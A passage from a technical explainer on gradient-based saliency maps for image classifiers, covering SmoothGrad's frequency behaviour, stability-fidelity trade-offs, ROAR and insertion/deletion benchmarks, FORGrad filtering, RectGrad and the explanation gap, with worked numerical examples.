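g(x) = (1/n) × [f(x + ε₁) + f(x + ε₂) + … + f(x + εₙ)],

where f is the original class score. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so the gradient of g at x is the SmoothGrad map at x. As the number of copies grows, g approaches a Gaussian-blurred version of the model, in which every image's score becomes a weighted average of the scores of the images around it. The blur spreads scores between neighbouring images, not between neighbouring pixels, which is why the map can stay sharp.

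Some software takes the absolute values of the gradients before averaging them, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

The blurred model is also a classifier, and it may classify an image differently from the original network. Checking this takes little extra computation, because SmoothGrad already runs the network on every noisy copy and the software can average the class scores along with the gradients. If the network classifies a photograph as "dog" but the averaged scores favour "wolf", the map shows the gradient of a function that doesn't reproduce the network's classification.

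To find out what the blur removes, take a score that rises and falls as a regular wave, f(x) = sin(wx), where w is its function frequency. Adding noise ε to the input gives

sin(w(x + ε)) = sin(wx) cos(wε) + cos(wx) sin(wε).

Positive and negative values of ε are equally likely, so the second term averages to zero. The average of cos(wε) over Gaussian noise is exp(−s²w²/2). The blurred score is therefore

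exp(−s²w²/2) × sin(wx),

which is the same wave at a smaller height. Its slope shrinks by the same factor. A wave with w = 1/s keeps about 61% of its height, one twice as fast keeps 14%, and one three times as fast keeps 1%. The same formula works for a whole image if w stands for the rate at which the wave oscillates along its steepest direction.

Taking a gradient amplifies the fast components of a function, because the slope of sin(wx) is w cos(wx), while averaging over noisy copies suppresses them. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) combines the two effects. For waves of equal height, the combined factor is w × exp(−s²w²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the noise. This factor is largest at w = 1/s, so a SmoothGrad map emphasises one band of function frequencies, which depends on the chosen noise level.

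### A trend with a ripple

Suppose that a score depends on the brightness x of a single pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x).

The first term is a steady upward trend and the second is a fast ripple. The raw slope is 1 + 5 cos(50x), so it varies between −4 and 6. With 10% noise, s = 0.1, and averaging shrinks the ripple by a factor of exp(−12.5), to about four millionths of its original height. The smoothed slope is therefore within 0.00002 of 1, whatever the pixel's original value.

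The table starts from a black pixel, where the raw slope is 6. It compares the actual change in the score with the change predicted by multiplying each slope by the step size.

| Increase in brightness | Actual change in score | Predicted from raw slope | Predicted from smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 6 | 1 |

The ripple goes from crest to trough when the pixel's brightness changes by about 0.063, or 16 levels out of 255. If the pixel starts on a crest and brightens by that amount, the ripple lowers the score by 0.2 and the trend raises it by only 0.063. The score therefore falls by 0.137, even though the smoothed slope is positive. Over a step of 1, the trend adds 1 and the ripple changes the score by at most 0.2, so the smoothed slope has the right sign for large changes but can have the wrong sign for small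 ones.

Painting this bright pixel black is a large change, so the smoothed slope would tend to do better in an elimination test on it. An attacker looking for the smallest change that alters the score would need the ripple, as with the sine classifier.

### The same photograph at different noise levels

Changing the noise level can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Take a score of sin(5a) + sin(50b), where a and b are the brightnesses of two pixels that both start at zero. Each pixel contributes between −1 and 1 to the score. With no noise, the slopes are 5 for the first pixel and 50 for the second. With 10% noise, the average slopes are 4.4 and 0.0002. The ranking reverses at about 4.3% noise. Both rankings are valid, since the second pixel matters more for tiny changes and its effect averages out over larger ones.

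Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much the noise level affects SmoothGrad maps of real networks by comparing maps made at a noise level of 0.2 with maps made at 0.1 and 0.3, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The maps varied considerably for two ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet, and were more consistent for adversarially trained versions of the same networks. One measure of consistency, rank correlation, was 2.5 times as high for the adversarially trained GoogLeNet as for the ordinary one. A plausible reason, based on the frequency calculation, is that adversarial training discourages sharp changes in the output, so these networks have less fast variation for the noise level to include or leave out.

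In one example, the ordinary ResNet's map became noisier as the noise level rose, although SmoothGrad is meant to make maps less noisy. Heavier noise may make the gradients vary more from copy to copy, which would leave more random error in the average over a fixed number of copies.

Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that people may be tempted to adjust the settings until a map matches what they expect to see. They propose averaging over a range of noise levels so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice. This makes maps easier to reproduce, but it also mixes the network's responses to small changes in the image with its responses to large ones. The multiple-models approach would keep these separate by making one map for each noise level.

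### Stability and fidelity

Apart from appearance, the main argument for smoothing is stability. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that users often assume an explanation for one input will also hold for similar inputs, and may make bad decisions if it doesn't. Researchers can also ask for stability under retraining, since two networks that learned the same task from different photographs should perhaps have similar maps.

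Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove bounds that suggest a trade-off. Their stability error measures, roughly, how much a map can be expected to change, in the worst case, if one training example is different. Their fidelity error is the largest expected distance between the smoothed map and the raw one. They show that

fidelity error ≤ Λ × s × √m,

where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the size of the network's weights. The bound has a simple logic. Under their assumptions, the gradient can change only so fast as the image moves, and noise of level s in m values moves the image a distance of about s√m. Their bound on the stability error shrinks towards zero as s grows.

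Both results are upper bounds, and an upper bound can rise without the error itself rising. In the ripple example, the bound on the fidelity error keeps growing with s, but the gap between the raw and smoothed slopes never exceeds 5, because smoothing can remove no more than the whole ripple. So the case for a trade-off in real networks depends on experiments.

For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ye and Farnia split the training photographs in half, trained a network on each half and compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. As they raised the noise level, these maps grew closer to each other and further from the raw maps, as the theory suggests.

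The maps were still far from identical. Ye and Farnia compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in maps from two ImageNet networks of the same design, each trained on 500,000 photographs. The overlap (shared pixels divided by pixels in either set) averaged 0.061 for raw maps and 0.122 for maps smoothed with 15% noise, so the networks shared roughly 57 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and 109 after it. Smoothing also increased the overlap between networks of different designs, but a second measure of visual similarity sometimes stayed the same or fell.

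Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the most stable explanation is one that never changes, such as the same blank map for every image. The overlap between the top pixels of two maps is a more informative measure of stability than a simple distance between them, because averaging can't improve the overlap just by shrinking every gradient towards zero.

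Even when two maps really agree, they can mislead if they come from different networks. Bansal and colleagues compared smoothed maps of an ordinary ResNet with raw gradient maps of its adversarially trained version. As they increased the number of noisy copies from 0 to 800, the similarity rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. Yet the two classifiers are very different. The ordinary one is right about 76% of the time on ImageNet, and the adversarially trained one 56%. Some of the extra similarity may come from less random error in the maps. But someone who saw only the smoothed map could easily conclude that the ordinary network was as robust as the adversarially trained one.

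Ye and Farnia argue that the right balance depends on the purpose. A doctor who uses a network to discover which part of the eye shows signs of anaemia wants a map that doesn't depend on the particular training sample. But an engineer who wants to know why one network misclassified a photograph needs a map that is faithful to that network, because the fault may be peculiar to it.

### The raw gradient as a yardstick

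Ye and Farnia measure fidelity by treating the raw gradient map as correct, so any smoothing counts as a loss. But if the raw gradient describes the network poorly, moving away from it might be an improvement. In the ripple example, the raw slope of 6 gives a prediction about six times too large for a step from black to white, while the smoothed slope is nearly right.

The best reply is to compare both maps with what the network does. Yeh and colleagues define a measure called infidelity, which is the average of

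[I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

over a chosen set of changes I to the image. Here Φ is the attribution map, and I · Φ multiplies each pixel's change by its score and adds up the results. This gives the change in output that one would predict from the map. The part in round brackets is the actual change. A lower infidelity means a better map, and the raw gradient has no special status in the formula.

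The best map, meaning the most accurate set of pixel weights, depends on the kind and size of changes the researcher chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove that for changes to one pixel at a time, the best map approaches the raw gradient as the changes shrink to zero. For Gaussian noise of level s in every pixel, Stein's lemma implies that the best map is SmoothGrad with the same s and unlimited copies.

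In the ripple example, which slope predicts better depends on the size of the change. For random changes of typical size 0.1, again starting from the black pixel and ignoring the limits of the brightness scale, predictions from the raw slope miss by about 0.5 and those from the smoothed slope by 0.07. For changes of typical size 0.001, the raw slope is almost perfect, while the smoothed slope misses by 0.005, most of the actual change in output of 0.006.

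Even the best available map can be inaccurate, because a single number per pixel can't describe both a trend and a ripple. With changes of typical size 0.1, the score typically moves by 0.12, so an error of 0.07 is more than half of the movement the map is supposed to predict.

Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing usually reduced infidelity as well as making maps more stable. They tested substantial changes to the input, so this is good evidence for smoothing when the question is about changes of that kind. Mehrpanah and colleagues' concern about the trade-off between complexity and faithfulness remains, because smoothing can still shift an explanation away from the original model. Their measure, the explanation gap, reflects how large this shift can be. The raw gradient is still the right yardstick for questions about very small changes, but not for every question.

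### Removing pixels and retraining

A map can also be tested without relying on the raw gradient, by deleting the pixels it ranks highest. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced an influential version of this test, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image using one attribution method, replaced a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network should do badly if the map had found the informative pixels.

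A network can fail on altered images simply because they look strange, so the experiment included retraining. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from about 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on similarly altered photographs reached 63.5%, so the photographs still contained most of the useful information.

The table gives the accuracy of the new networks on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap, a set of photographs of birds. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. With no pixels removed, accuracy was 84.5% on Food-101 and 66.7% on Birdsnap.

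| How the pixels were ranked | Food-101, 50% removed | Food-101, 90% removed | Birdsnap, 50% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.8% | 68.4% | 51.1% | 38.1% |
| Raw gradient | 83.1% | 78.4% | 58.3% | 56.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0% | 83.1% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 64.8% | 8.3% | 33.0% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 67.4% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 9.2% |

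Plain SmoothGrad was one of the worst methods. It did worse than the raw gradient, and both did worse than random. Squaring each gradient before averaging made SmoothGrad one of the best methods.

Part of the contrast comes from how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used signed values for plain SmoothGrad, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient came last even if it had a large effect. Their figures suggest that this mattered a lot. On Food-101, new networks reached 83.3% accuracy when given only the top-ranked 10% of pixels, 83.1% with only the bottom-ranked 10%, and about 68% with a random 10%. Both ends of the ranking apparently contained informative pixels, so deleting one end left those at the other intact. Squaring solves this by putting large positive and large negative gradients together at the top.

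But the sign can't be the whole explanation, because squaring a single raw gradient brought only small gains. Squaring before averaging also preserves the fluctuation that plain averaging cancels. For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. In the ripple example, the average slope is 1 and the variance is 12.5, so the average squared slope is 13.5, and nearly all of that comes from the ripple.

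Hooker and colleagues saw signs of this in real networks. For many images, the square of the average gradient was much smaller than the average squared gradient, so the squared version of SmoothGrad is nearly the same as VarGrad. The two most successful methods in the table therefore rank pixels largely by the fluctuation that SmoothGrad was designed to remove. If that fluctuation were unrelated to the content of the image, these methods should have done no better than chance.

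Mehrpanah and colleagues also favour squared gradients, because positive and negative values can't cancel. However, they derive a formula in which noise suppresses fast waves in the squared average too, and this doesn't hold in general. For f(x) = sin(wx), the average squared slope is

(w²/2) × [1 + exp(−2s²w²) cos(2wx)].

More noise removes the second term in the brackets but leaves the 1, so fast waves still dominate the squared map.

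One weakness of the benchmark, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain. If the original network recognised a dog by its outline and the map correctly highlighted the outline, the retrained network could learn to use the fur instead, and the map would get a poor score.

The test also gives better scores to maps that mark solid patches of pixels for removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting 90% of each photograph in a set of bird images, neither of which used any information about the network. A new network was right 62% of the time when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 5% of the time when they formed one random rectangle, because scattered deletions leave nearby pixels from which a network can fill in the gaps.

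Song and colleagues then blurred finished attribution maps before running the test. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about it, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that squared averages and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels that were more scattered. Some of these two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the region they remove, whether or not the original network used every part of it.

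## Fine patterns in gradients and the dispute over filtering them out

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image but never mixes neighbouring pixels, so a chequered pattern that appears in every copy's gradient remains in the average. Muzellec and colleagues regard such patterns as a by-product of how networks shrink images, and filter them out. Mehrpanah and colleagues think the patterns reflect abrupt changes in the function the network has learned, and that filtering them out therefore hides part of the network's behaviour. The two groups disagree about filtering, although most of their findings are compatible.

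### Where the chequered pattern comes from

A convolutional network usually shrinks a picture in one of two ways. Max-pooling divides an activation map into small blocks, often two by two, and keeps only the largest number in each. Striding moves a filter across the map in steps of two or more positions, so the filter produces fewer numbers.

Both leave a pattern in the gradient when the software computes it backwards from the class score. If a block contains 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, max-pooling passes on only the 0.9. Slightly changing any of the other three numbers doesn't affect the output, so their gradients are zero and the 0.9 receives the whole gradient. Average-pooling, which passes on the mean of the block, would give each number a quarter of it. With max-pooling, the gradient looks chequered because every block has one bright position and three dark ones.

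With striding, a filter three positions wide might move two positions at a time along a row, covering positions 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers positions 3 and 5 twice but positions 2, 4 and 6 only once, so if its weights are equal, the gradient alternates between high and low.

Muzellec and colleagues measured this effect layer by layer. They used a Fourier transform to split each layer's gradient into waves of different spatial frequencies, then fitted a straight line to the strength of the waves across frequencies. A steep downward slope means the gradient consists mostly of broad patches, and a slope near zero means it has a lot of fine variation. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the slope jumped towards zero at each shrinking step and changed little in between.

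The size of the picture also changes at those steps, which makes the gradients before and after hard to compare. Comparing different networks gives better evidence. When the researchers replaced max-pooling and striding with average-pooling, the gradients had much less fine variation, although some remained. In VGG16, an older network, fine variation also fell when max-pooling moved one position at a time, so that it no longer shrank the picture.

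An untrained ResNet-50, with random weights, had nearly the same profile as the trained one. An untrained VGG16 had slightly grainier gradients than the trained one. Muzellec and colleagues add in their conference slides that the effect builds up with depth and that training does not reduce it.

This is good evidence about what causes the graininess. A network can have a grainy gradient without learning anything, so graininess alone doesn't show that it has learned to use fur or any other fine detail. But the profile measures only the amount of fine variation, and the trained weights still determine where that variation occurs and its sign.

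The chequered gradient is the exact derivative of the function that the network computes, even though the pattern comes from max-pooling. Max-pooling is part of the network, and a slight change to the 0.2 has no effect on the output.

The gradient becomes misleading for larger changes. If the 0.9 falls to zero, the gradient predicts that the block's output will also fall to zero, but the output stops at 0.4, which is now the largest number in the block. If the two largest numbers in a block are 0.90 and 0.89, a change of just over 0.01 can move the whole gradient from one position to its neighbour. For larger changes, a map that shares the score between the two positions describes the network better, and this is probably the best argument for blurring a gradient across pixels.

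### Whether a filtered gradient still predicts the output

Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the fine pattern carries information. They changed an image, recorded how the network's output changed, and compared this with the change predicted by the gradient. They repeated the comparison with gradients filtered more and more heavily, and with three uninformative substitutes: all zeros, the gradient's own values in shuffled order, and random noise.

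The filtered gradients predicted the output almost as well as the raw gradient, and substituting zeros or shuffled values gave worse predictions. On two other networks, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the errors from these substitutes were about ten times those from even the most heavily filtered gradient. The researchers concluded that the fine variation is "non-informative and can be considered as noise".

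The strength of this evidence depends on how they changed the images. For example, a classifier with four pixels and weights 3, −1, 3, −1 has a gradient that is the sum of a broad part (1, 1, 1, 1) and a fine part (2, −2, 2, −2). A filter that removes the fine part leaves only the broad part.

| Change to the image | Actual change in score | Predicted from raw gradient | Predicted from filtered gradient |
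|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels up by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pixels 1 and 2 up by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pixels 1 and 3 up by 0.1, 2 and 4 down by 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Filtering doesn't make the prediction less accurate if neighbouring pixels change together, but the filtered prediction misses the whole effect if they change in opposite directions. With independent random noise of 0.1 in each pixel, the score typically changes by 0.45 and the filtered prediction is typically off by 0.40.

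The paper describes its changes to the image only as different values of a shift ε. They can't have been uniform brightening, because shuffling a gradient leaves its sum unchanged, so the shuffled gradient would have predicted as well as the raw one. The changes may have been mostly broad, or large enough that the fine part of the gradient at the original image no longer predicted anything. In the second case, filtering is harmless for changes of that size.

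Neither possibility covers adversarial changes, which an attacker chooses to move the output as much as possible, and the paper doesn't report testing any. For a given sum of squared pixel changes, the most effective small change follows the raw gradient, including its fine pattern. The filtered gradient predicts only a fraction of that change's effect, equal to the broad pattern's share of the gradient's sum of squares. For the four-pixel classifier, that share is 4 out of 20, or 20%.

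Neither group reports a more direct test, which would change the image along the removed pattern in increasingly large steps and compare the effect on the network's output with that of a shuffled copy of the pattern. For tiny steps, the removed pattern must have the larger effect because it is part of the derivative. The test would be useful for finding the step size at which this advantage disappears. The pattern makes a difference to the output for steps smaller than that, so a map can leave it out only when explaining the effect of larger changes.

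### FORGrad and the scores that set its cut-off

Muzellec and colleagues call their filter FORGrad, short for "Fourier reparation of the gradient". It splits the gradient into waves, deletes those above a cut-off frequency and reassembles the rest. In an image 224 pixels wide, a cut-off of 10 cycles per image removes waves that repeat more often than about every 22 pixels. That cut-off was the best they found for one method, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. With a cut-off of 5, the map became too diffuse to read.

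They chose the cut-off separately for each network and each kind of map, using two scores:

- **Deletion** removes the pixels of a photograph from the highest-ranked to the lowest, replacing them with a fixed value, and records the probability of the class at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A low score is good, since the probability should collapse once the important pixels are gone.
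- **Insertion** starts from a blank image and adds the real pixels in the same order. A high score is good.

Suppose the probability is 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 after deleting 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of pixels, and 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 after inserting the same percentages. The areas under the deletion and insertion curves are about 0.21 and 0.66. Muzellec and colleagues call the difference, here 0.45, faithfulness. They selected the cut-off that made it highest on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and reported results on a different 1,280.

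As a second check, they blanked out random sets of pixels and measured how well each set's total score correlated with the drop in the network's output. The table gives both measures for ResNet-50, where higher is better.

| Map | Insertion minus deletion, unfiltered | Filtered | Correlation, unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
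| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Filtering raised the first measure considerably for the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. It brought them close to RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records the output. RISE scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered raw gradient took less than one second. Filtering also made most maps more stable when the researchers added noise to the image.

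The correlation hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to a bias in the measure towards scattered maps, and they have some evidence for it. They made maps unrelated to the network by placing a smooth blob at a random position, then made scattered versions by moving the blob's pixels to random places. The scattered maps had a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.14 for the blobs. But even if the measure is biased, its lack of improvement is not evidence in favour of the filter.

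Filtering did not improve VarGrad, and unfiltered VarGrad did almost as well as the best filtered map. So the variation between noisy copies helps locate pixels that matter to the network, as it did in the retraining experiments of Hooker and colleagues.

The benefit of filtering also depends on the network. For a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, filtering raised the raw gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10, though it raised SmoothGrad's from 0.11 to 0.17. The small effect on the raw gradient is consistent with the researchers' view that max-pooling contributes to the pattern.

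### Whether the scores favour smooth maps

The meaningless maps also show that smoothness alone doesn't give a map a good score on insertion minus deletion. The random blobs scored −0.02 and the scattered versions 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the raw gradient in the same experiment.

This control leaves out the more important case, a map that already contains some information about where the object is. Blurring such a map gathers scattered high scores into a solid region. Insertion then reveals a recognisable piece of the dog early on, whereas without blurring it would reveal the same number of pixels as scattered dots.

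Several findings suggest that this accounts for part of the improvement. In a further experiment with ResNet-50, Muzellec and colleagues filled the removed areas with random noise instead of a fixed value. Filtering improved the raw gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but made its deletion score slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. For SmoothGrad, it improved the insertion score from 0.31 to 0.34 and left the deletion score at 0.13. If filtering had uncovered the pixels the network depends on most, one would expect the deletion score to improve too.

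They also tried filtering the finished map instead of the gradient. This worked just as well for the raw gradient map, again raising the score from 0.18 to 0.28. For SmoothGrad, it raised the score to 0.32, about two thirds of the gain from filtering the gradient, which raised it to 0.37. Filtering the finished map adds no information about the network, and neither did the blurring that improved scores in Song and colleagues' retraining tests. Rao (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, also found that smoothing finished maps greatly improved how well some methods located the right part of an image, and that the effect differed between network designs.

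The insertion gains still have value. Insertion resembles an elimination test done in stages, since the network receives only the highest-ranked pixels at each step. The regions ranked highest in the filtered maps restored more of the network's output, so these maps better locate the evidence sufficient for that output.

However, insertion can't show whether the network ignores fine detail. The test uses the filtered map only to order the pixels, then inserts them from the original photograph at full sharpness. If a network recognises a dog entirely by its fur, a map showing only a smooth blob over the dog still gets an excellent score, because inserting those pixels restores the fur. Testing whether the network uses fine detail would require blurring the photograph as well.

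### A network whose correct map is speckled

Another weakness of deletion and insertion is that a half-deleted photograph is unlike the images the network was trained on. In the experiment with meaningless maps, deleting pixels in the order given by the raw gradient scored 0.127, and deleting scattered pixels at random scored 0.138, almost as good. Much of the fall in probability apparently comes from the damage that scattered gaps do to any picture.

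Zhang and colleagues measured how far this distorts the scores by using networks with weights set by hand. One network counts the pixels of several known colours and picks the most common colour. In the correct map, pixels of the winning colour have positive scores, pixels of the other known colours have negative scores, and the background scores zero. To imitate a trained network's erratic response to unfamiliar images, they added channels that react to any unknown colour and feed into the count through random connections.

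They then ranked eight explanation methods by how well their maps matched the pixels that truly favoured the answer, and ranked them again using the insertion and deletion tests. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Network's response to unknown colours | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 |

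When the responses were erratic, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the true ranking. It put Integrated Gradients first, although the method's true rank was seventh. Black replacement pixels caused this, even though the normal background was a grey so dark that few people would notice the difference.

Insertion and deletion scores can work well when the replacement colour is one the network was built to handle. This was the case in a second hand-built network, which counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Adapted versions of the two scores had correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the truth. Real photographs contain no such neutral colour, so the correlations for trained networks like ResNet-50 probably fall between those for the two hand-built networks. This is a serious reservation about FORGrad's results, because its filter mainly improves the insertion score.

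The same network counts pixels, which few trained networks do, but it shows that a correct map can be speckled. Zhang and colleagues filled patches of each image with pixels that were white or black at random. The count depends on every white pixel and no black ones, so the correct map is as speckled as the image. Three methods that produce smooth maps by design, including Grad-CAM, ranked below all the other real methods and above only random and constant maps. The ranking did not include raw gradients, SmoothGrad or FORGrad.

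### A patch that carries no information

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested a case in which the speckle had to be wrong. They covered the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same ten-by-ten patch of random pixels and trained a network on these images. Since the patch was identical in every image, it couldn't help the network tell the classes apart. The network was about as accurate as usual, but its raw gradient maps still had clearly non-zero values inside the patch.

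The researchers took this as evidence that raw gradient maps can be misleading. They added that this doesn't show that all speckle comes from irrelevant features. Their explanation is that networks fail to discard irrelevant features between input and output, and the gradient then passes back through every active unit, whether or not that unit matters to the decision.

A patch can be useless for the task and still affect the network's score. Suppose the score is the evidence from the rest of the picture plus 2p, where p is the brightness of one patch pixel and is always 0.7 in training. The 2p term then has the same effect in training as a fixed bonus of 1.4, so training need not reduce the weight of 2 to zero. If someone later darkens the pixel to 0.2, the score drops by 1, so the gradient of 2 at that pixel is correct.

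Kim and colleagues don't report changing the patch to see whether the network's answers changed, which would have been the elimination test for this case. Another option was to put a different random patch in each training image. A network that responded to the patch would then make more mistakes, so training would discourage that response.

In a related result, Zhang and colleagues found that a network doesn't necessarily rely on every feature that would help with its task. They trained a network to distinguish two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. Either object was enough to tell the images apart. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the edge objects, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the central ones.

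Whether the gradient inside the patch is misleading depends on what we want to explain. The patch can't explain why the network calls one training image a frog and another a truck, because it is the same in both. But it may well belong in an explanation of what would change the network's answer.

To remove the speckle, Kim and colleagues proposed a method called RectGrad. When software computes an ordinary gradient in a ReLU network, it passes the gradient back through every unit with a positive activation. RectGrad passes it back only where

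activation × gradient > τ,

with the threshold τ set separately in each layer so that only the top few per cent of units pass. Along with DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference image, RectGrad assigned the least importance to the random patch.

In the researchers' own example, four units have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gradients 1, 10, −100 and 1,000, so their products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only the unit with the largest product passes, RectGrad keeps the second. It drops the third, which has by far the largest effect on the score, because that effect counts against the class. It also drops the fourth, although raising that unit's activation by 0.01 would add 10 to the score. This is reasonable for a map of the evidence in favour of a class, but not for a map of what could change the answer.

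The threshold also affects how much context the maps show. In maps of a cabbage butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles highlighted the insect and flowers or grass, which the researchers thought might help the network identify it. Above the 95th percentile, the maps highlighted mainly the spots on its wings.

RectGrad did find informative pixels. Kim and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked pixels and retrained the network. The average accuracy, where higher is better, was 0.66 with RectGrad's ranking, 0.55 with the raw gradient's and 0.56 with a random one. The methods barely differed when Kim and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels instead, a test in which lower accuracy is better. The average was then 0.54 for RectGrad and 0.56 for both the raw gradient and random deletion.

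### Sharp transitions in the learned function

The function a ReLU network computes has many abrupt changes of slope, and a single pixel can sometimes alter the network's prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that this sharpness appears as grain in a raw gradient map.

They measure grain by expected frequency, the average spatial frequency of a map weighted by the strength of each wave:

EF = ω₁S₁ + ω₂S₂ + …,

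where S₁ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω₁, and so on. A map with half its power at 2 waves per image and half at 10 has an expected frequency of 6. Before the calculation they replace each pixel's score with its rank, so a few extreme pixels can't dominate. Their published figures are on a different scale and are useful only for comparisons.

Their main theorem makes the link between the two kinds of frequency more precise. Informally, for trained networks and images whose neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, when the power of the network's function fades more slowly at high function frequencies, the power of its raw gradient map also fades more slowly at high spatial frequencies.

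The proof treats the network as scoring an image by its similarity to training images, and considers just one training image. At each pixel, d is how much brighter the new image is than the training image. Along a row of pixels, d might go from −0.2 to 0.2. The table gives the slope of the similarity at each pixel for two measures: exp(−|d|), which has a sharp peak where the images match, and exp(−d²), which has a rounded one.

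| Difference in brightness | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, sharp peak | 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.82 |
| Slope, rounded peak | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.38 |

With the sharp peak, the slope jumps from 0.90 to −0.90 where the two brightness curves cross, which appears in the gradient map as an abrupt edge between neighbouring pixels. With the rounded peak, the slope changes gradually. The theorem requires neighbouring pixels to be similar because, if the images varied greatly from pixel to pixel, the curves would cross so often that both measures would produce speckle.

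The argument has gaps, most of which Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison with sharp-peaked similarity comes from a theory of extremely wide networks. The condition on neighbouring pixels rules out sharp edges, which are common in real photographs. The researchers also assume, without proof, that the features a network learns are as smooth across space as the images, and note that this may not hold before training. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the graininess that Muzellec and colleagues found in untrained networks.

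The experiments are more persuasive. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function called SoftPlus,

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)),

and trained networks that differed only in β. A large β gives almost exactly ReLU, with a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. With β = 0.9, the slope rises gently, from 0.29 at x = −1 to 0.71 at x = 1. On ImageNette, this version roughly halved the expected frequency of the raw gradient map. The rest of the design was the same, so differences in pooling or striding can't explain the drop.

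The networks were small, with only five layers on ImageNette, and the researchers stopped training them at 60% accuracy because the smoother ones learned more slowly. When training continued until it levelled off, the smoother networks were less accurate, and the trend in graininess was less clear. Mehrpanah and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy as a result of restricting what the network can learn. If so, sharp transitions help networks classify, and filtering them out hides something useful. But the researchers also point out that standard ways of choosing initial weights suit ReLU better, so the smoother networks may just have been harder to train.

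The pattern reversed in a vision transformer, where the version with ReLU had an expected frequency of 0.239 and the version with GELU, a rounded alternative, had 0.248. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations during training, generally made the maps much grainier. Adding noise to the training images had almost no effect, although Smilkov and colleagues had found that it made maps sharper.

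These results are consistent with the evidence about max-pooling, because max-pooling and ReLU both create sharp transitions in the function. ReLU outputs the larger of a number and zero, and max-pooling outputs the largest number in a block, so the slope of each changes abruptly when a different value becomes the largest. One group reduced the grain by changing the pooling and the other by changing the activation function, and both changes altered what the network computes.

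The amount of grain can still make the network seem to rely on sharp transitions more than it does. Mehrpanah and colleagues showed in their earlier work that taking a gradient amplifies components that vary quickly. A grainy map therefore shows that the function has sharp transitions, but not that they decide many of the network's answers.

### The explanation gap

To measure what smoothing loses, Mehrpanah and colleagues also define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradient of the original network and that of its smoothed surrogate, summed over the training data. They use the raw gradient map as the baseline, as Ye and Farnia did. It has no surrogate, so its gap is zero by definition.

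The surrogate is implicit in most explanation methods, so the researchers estimate the gap as the difference in expected frequency between the raw map and the smoothed one. The table gives their results for the ImageNette networks.

| Map | Expected frequency, ReLU | Gap | Expected frequency, SoftPlus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
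| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

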